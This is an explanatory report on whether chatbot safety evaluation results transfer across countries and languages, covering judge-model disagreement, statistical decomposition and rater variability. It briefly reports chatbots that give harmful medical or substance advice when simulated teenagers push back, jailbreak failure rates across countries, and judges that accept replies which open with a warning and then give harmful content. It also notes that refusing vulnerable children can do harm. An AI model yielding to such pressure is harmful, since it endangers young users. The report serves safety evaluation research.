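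The judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted such replies. In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement was at least as large as the safety gap the institutes were trying to measure.

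A test can show a difference between countries where there is none if the judge misses more unacceptable replies in one language than in another. Suppose that 20% of a model's replies are unacceptable in each of two languages, and that the judge misses 10% of those in the first language and 60% in the second. The measured rates would be 18% and 8%, and the model would appear more than twice as safe in the second country.

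The institutes' next test covered AI agents, which use tools such as email or payment systems to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one model used to judge the agents disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so no single correction would work for every language. The two agents behaved safely in only 46% and 23% of tasks on average. One agent did better in English, but the other did not.

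Both tests used human reviewers as the standard, though most languages in the first test had only a few. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues recommend more varied reviewers, blind checks and repeated runs. The network has since completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this guidance should make evaluations easier to compare.

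Some members still depend on others to run the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from reviewing replies to writing fraud tasks for the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. If Kenya cannot run models itself, it has to wait for another institute to repeat the Kiswahili test whenever a developer releases a new version.

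## When a safety result from one market holds in another

Developers and governments cannot repeat every safety evaluation in every country each time a model changes. They have to rely partly on transfer, which means using a safety result from one market as evidence about another. The two markets don't need identical users for this. A developer who knows the new market's user mix can reweight the harm rates it has already measured, just as BlenderBot 3's figures give an estimate for a more hostile population. But the estimate will be right only if five conditions hold:

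1. The developer tested every kind of conversation that occurs in the new market. Microsoft's user studies before Tay's release apparently did not cover an organised attack.
2. The harm rate within each kind is the same in both markets. In the jailbreak tests by Choi and colleagues, Grok-4.20 failed far more often on Spanish prompts than on American ones.
3. People in both markets judge the same output harmful. XiaoBing's remark about going to America was a failure only by Chinese standards.
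4. The deployed system is the same, including its instructions and filters. XiaoBing probably had different topic limits on QQ and WeChat.
5. Learning does not change the system after release. XiaoIce came to take most of its replies from its own past conversations, so a test from its first months would no longer have described it.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply a trial's result to patients who were not in the trial. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists the usual assumptions: the trial must represent everyone in the target population, people with the same relevant characteristics must respond to the treatment in the same way, both groups must receive the same version of it, and there must be no interference between people inside and outside the trial. The last assumption is usually reasonable for a pill, since one patient's dose does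 not change another's. A chatbot that learns from its users breaks it, because one person's messages can affect the replies other people receive.

### Separating the user mix from the harm rates

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two populations' death rates. One part comes from the make-up of the populations, such as their ages, and the other from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula. Applied to a chatbot in markets A and B, it is

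R_B − R_A = Σ (s_B − s_A) × (h_A + h_B)/2 + Σ (h_B − h_A) × (s_A + s_B)/2

Each sum Σ runs over the kinds of conversation, and s and h are their shares and harm rates, as before. The first sum is the part due to the user mix, with each change in share multiplied by the average of the two markets' harm rates. The second is the part due to the system's rates, with each change in harm rate multiplied by the average of the two shares. Demographers call these parts the composition effect and the rate effect (Sauerberg 2026, *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*). Because the weights are averages, neither market serves as the standard for the other.

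A developer could overlook conversations about a fraud that depends on a local custom, such as the *jeonse* deposits that South Korean tenants pay.

| Kind of conversation | Share in A | Share in B | Harm rate in A | Harm rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hostile | 10% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Local | 0% | 5% | Never tested | 20% |
| **Overall rate** | | | **0.65%** | **1.85%** |

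The developer has tested the system only in A. It knows that B's users are more hostile, but it counts the local conversations as ordinary. Reweighting A's results then predicts

75% × 0.5% + 25% × 2% = 0.875%

The true rate is more than twice as high. Data from B would reveal the error after release, but might not reveal its cause. If the developer counts local conversations as ordinary, the harm rate in "ordinary" conversations appears to be 1.8% in B. The formula then attributes about 0.13 points of the 1.2-percentage-point gap between the markets to the user mix and 1.07 to the harm rates. The developer would conclude that its model works worse in B, and might spend months improving the model's command of the local language.

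The answer reverses if the developer counts the local kind of conversation separately. Suppose the same system would also fail in 20% of these conversations in A if anyone there started one. The harm rates are then identical in both markets, and the user mix accounts for all 1.2 points. Both answers are arithmetically correct, so the developer cannot choose between them using the formula alone and needs to know what the conversations are about.

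### When users push back

Most tests sort conversations by subject, but a user's reaction to the chatbot can also change the harm rate. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations, with a language model playing a teenager aged 13 to 17. Twelve American clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 basic scenarios. When a chatbot set a limit, for example by declining to give a diagnosis, the researchers continued the same conversation in different ways, including one in which the teenager accepted the limit and another in which the teenager put emotional pressure on the chatbot to answer anyway.

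The researchers ran the test with and without added instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and asking it to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. Pushing back raised the failure rate in both versions.

| Type of failure | Increase without added instructions | Increase with added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
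| Mental health diagnosis | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

The conversations were identical up to the teenager's reaction, so the increases are good evidence that the reaction mattered. If teenagers in one country usually accepted a refusal and those in another usually argued, the same system would have a different harm rate in each country when a teenager asked for a diagnosis. It is unknown whether teenagers do differ in this way. Mock and colleagues did not compare countries or involve real teenagers, and their scenarios came from American clinical practice.

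The added instructions had a larger effect than the pushback, lowering the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Both figures are higher than the rate for a typical conversation, because a chatbot failed a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Because the effect varied by type of failure, a developer that added such instructions in only one country could not use a single correction factor to predict results in the others. It might also choose the wrong model for those countries, since GPT-6.1 Sol had the fewest failures without the instructions and Muse Spark 1.3 had the fewest with them.

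### Disagreement among judges

A harm rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked 96 people in the United States and India to judge the last reply in each of 990 chatbot conversations. Each conversation received 40 ratings on 24 safety questions. American raters agreed with one another significantly more than Indian raters did. The average distance between two raters' answers was 0.030 among Americans and 0.064 among Indians (0 means identical). An Indian panel may therefore need more members than an American one to represent its country equally well.

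*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides American and Indian ratings of 990 conversations so that others can study cultural differences in judgments of safety. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". If a developer asked two panels of three people from the same population to judge such a conversation, the panels' majorities would disagree nearly half the time by chance alone. If one panel were American and the other Indian, the developer could easily mistake this disagreement for a cultural difference. Individual raters were also inconsistent. Of the 19 who took part twice, four months apart, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times.

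Raters can disagree less if they judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and raters gave each reply one judgement for safety, which included local law, and another for cultural appropriateness. A chatbot that encourages someone to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is helping them break the law. Recommending a clock as a gift endangers nobody, but it may be inappropriate because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. A lawyer could settle the e-cigarette case for the whole country, but the clock case depends on how many people still take offence.

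Agreement among raters was nearly complete in Singapore and Bangladesh but only moderate in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Among Korean raters, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Language may not explain this difference, because an outside company supplied the raters for the English prompts, while members of the research team rated the Korean ones. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of replies in Arabic, some replies received every score from 1 to 5. Of the 50 most disputed replies, 14 concerned politics or sect and 10 concerned religion.

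Experts in a single country can disagree as well. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from a child, with two real chatbot replies to each message. When a chatbot advised a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it.

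Some practitioners also doubted that their advice would suit other places. One warned that telling a pregnant teenager to talk to her parents could be "life-threatening" in some communities. Another wondered whether a question about teenage pregnancy came from outside the United States, or from a state where abortion was illegal. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners in other countries might raise concerns that the Americans did not. If an American panel approved the advice to talk to one's parents, that would be weak evidence that the advice is safe in a country where families punish such pregnancies severely. It might not even be safe for every American family.

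### Results that probably transfer

Some safety judgements are less contested. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm and less about the extremes, although the study did not compare countries. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, also agreed strongly on plainly safe and plainly harmful items and much less on sensitive ones. People in most countries would probably want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, so a developer entering a new market mainly has to check that this refusal still works in the local language and against disguised requests.

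Even a well-protected model's harm rate can differ between countries. Claude-4.5-Sonnet resisted most jailbreaks in every country that Choi and colleagues tested, but it failed about 20 times as often in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. Its US result correctly indicated that it would be among the safest models elsewhere, but would have been a poor predictor of how often it would fail.

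Counting refusals as safe is also more reliable for some requests than for others. The practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study thought that refusing to answer a vulnerable child could do harm. One feared that it would confirm a lonely child's belief that "you can never reach out for any type of support". In both the original market and the new one, a high refusal rate is therefore reassuring when the requests are about bombs, but could indicate harm when they come from frightened teenagers.

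The effect of a design change may transfer better than an absolute score. *CompanionSim* (2026) compared raters in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Their baseline ratings of chatbots differed substantially, with Nigerians giving the highest, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how they reacted to companion-like behaviour. This doesn't prove that their reactions were the same. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that the effects of humanlike design on engagement and trust varied across the ten countries it covered.

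A failed safety test in one market is better evidence about other markets than a passed one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproducible harmful reply shows what a model can do, but a test that finds no failures cannot show that the model is incapable of harm. A developer who can reproduce a dangerous reply in one country should expect it in others that use the same system, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

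### Remedies and their cost

Local testers can find kinds of conversation that a foreign developer would miss. Teams wrote the prompts for *Pluralis* independently, and fewer than 1% of the text-and-picture combinations appeared in more than one place. But a few local people cannot represent a whole country. The four Hindi-language and four Tamil-language raters in India all identified as Hindu, so they could have missed things that would offend Indian Muslims.

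Testing every kind of conversation in every market would take a lot of work. Kaur calculates that if the true harm rate is 1%, a developer needs 299 independent prompts to reduce the chance of seeing no failures to below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. Running the 299-prompt test on five kinds of conversation in 50 markets would take about 75,000 prompts, and if three people rated each reply, they would make about 225,000 judgements. The developer would have to repeat this for every important new version. Parrish and colleagues concluded that human raters alone could not keep up with continuous testing, and used the raters' ratings to build an automated judge.

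A developer can avoid most of this work by testing the kinds of conversation it knows least about. In the invented market B, the ordinary and hostile conversations contribute 0.85 points to the overall harm rate if A's results transfer. The untested 5% of conversations could add 0 to 5 points, so the forecast ranges from 0.85% to 5.85%. If the developer then tests 100 of these local conversations and finds 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the local harm rate is about 13% to 29%, which narrows the overall forecast to between 1.5% and 2.3%. Those 100 tests would improve the forecast more than thousands of additional tests on ordinary conversations.

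**Staged release** means offering the chatbot to a small group in the new market first and expanding only if the results are acceptable. It helps when nobody thought to test a kind of conversation that occurs in the new market. In market B, 1% of conversations are local ones with a harmful reply, so the first 299 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who knows the market still has to recognise the reply as harmful. The first users may be friendlier than later ones, as Meta believed BlenderBot 3's were, and a short trial would not reveal emotional dependence that takes months to develop. Unlike a laboratory test, a staged release also exposes real people to the failures it finds.

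**Monitoring by market** continues these checks after the full release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can also use past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and calculated how often its replies were bad. These forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured in actual use after the release.

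For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product rather than from changes in what users wrote. One type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Matching the deployed system can therefore matter more than matching the users, at least when both groups use ChatGPT within a few months of each other. Users in two countries may differ more than those groups did. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, which suggests that an old result can remain useful in a stable market.

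OpenAI could run this method separately for each country if local people checked the automated graders. A company entering a new market has no past conversations from it, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on the public WildChat logs were informative, though weaker. Those logs record users' countries, so outside researchers could also try the method country by country.

Reporting results separately for each market would let others judge whether a result transfers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should require developers to state which populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions a test covers, with evidence for each. A global average can almost completely hide a small country's harm rate. If market A supplied 95% of the conversations and market B the rest, the combined harm rate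 would be 0.71%, barely above A's own rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's formula needs only the shares and rates for each group, not individual records. A company could therefore publish these shares and rates for each market without releasing anyone's conversations, although the rates for small markets would be imprecise.

Such a table would also need a date, because users, laws and ideas of harm change. The safety benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) knew that such changes could make their tests less valid, but only one reported updating his benchmark regularly.
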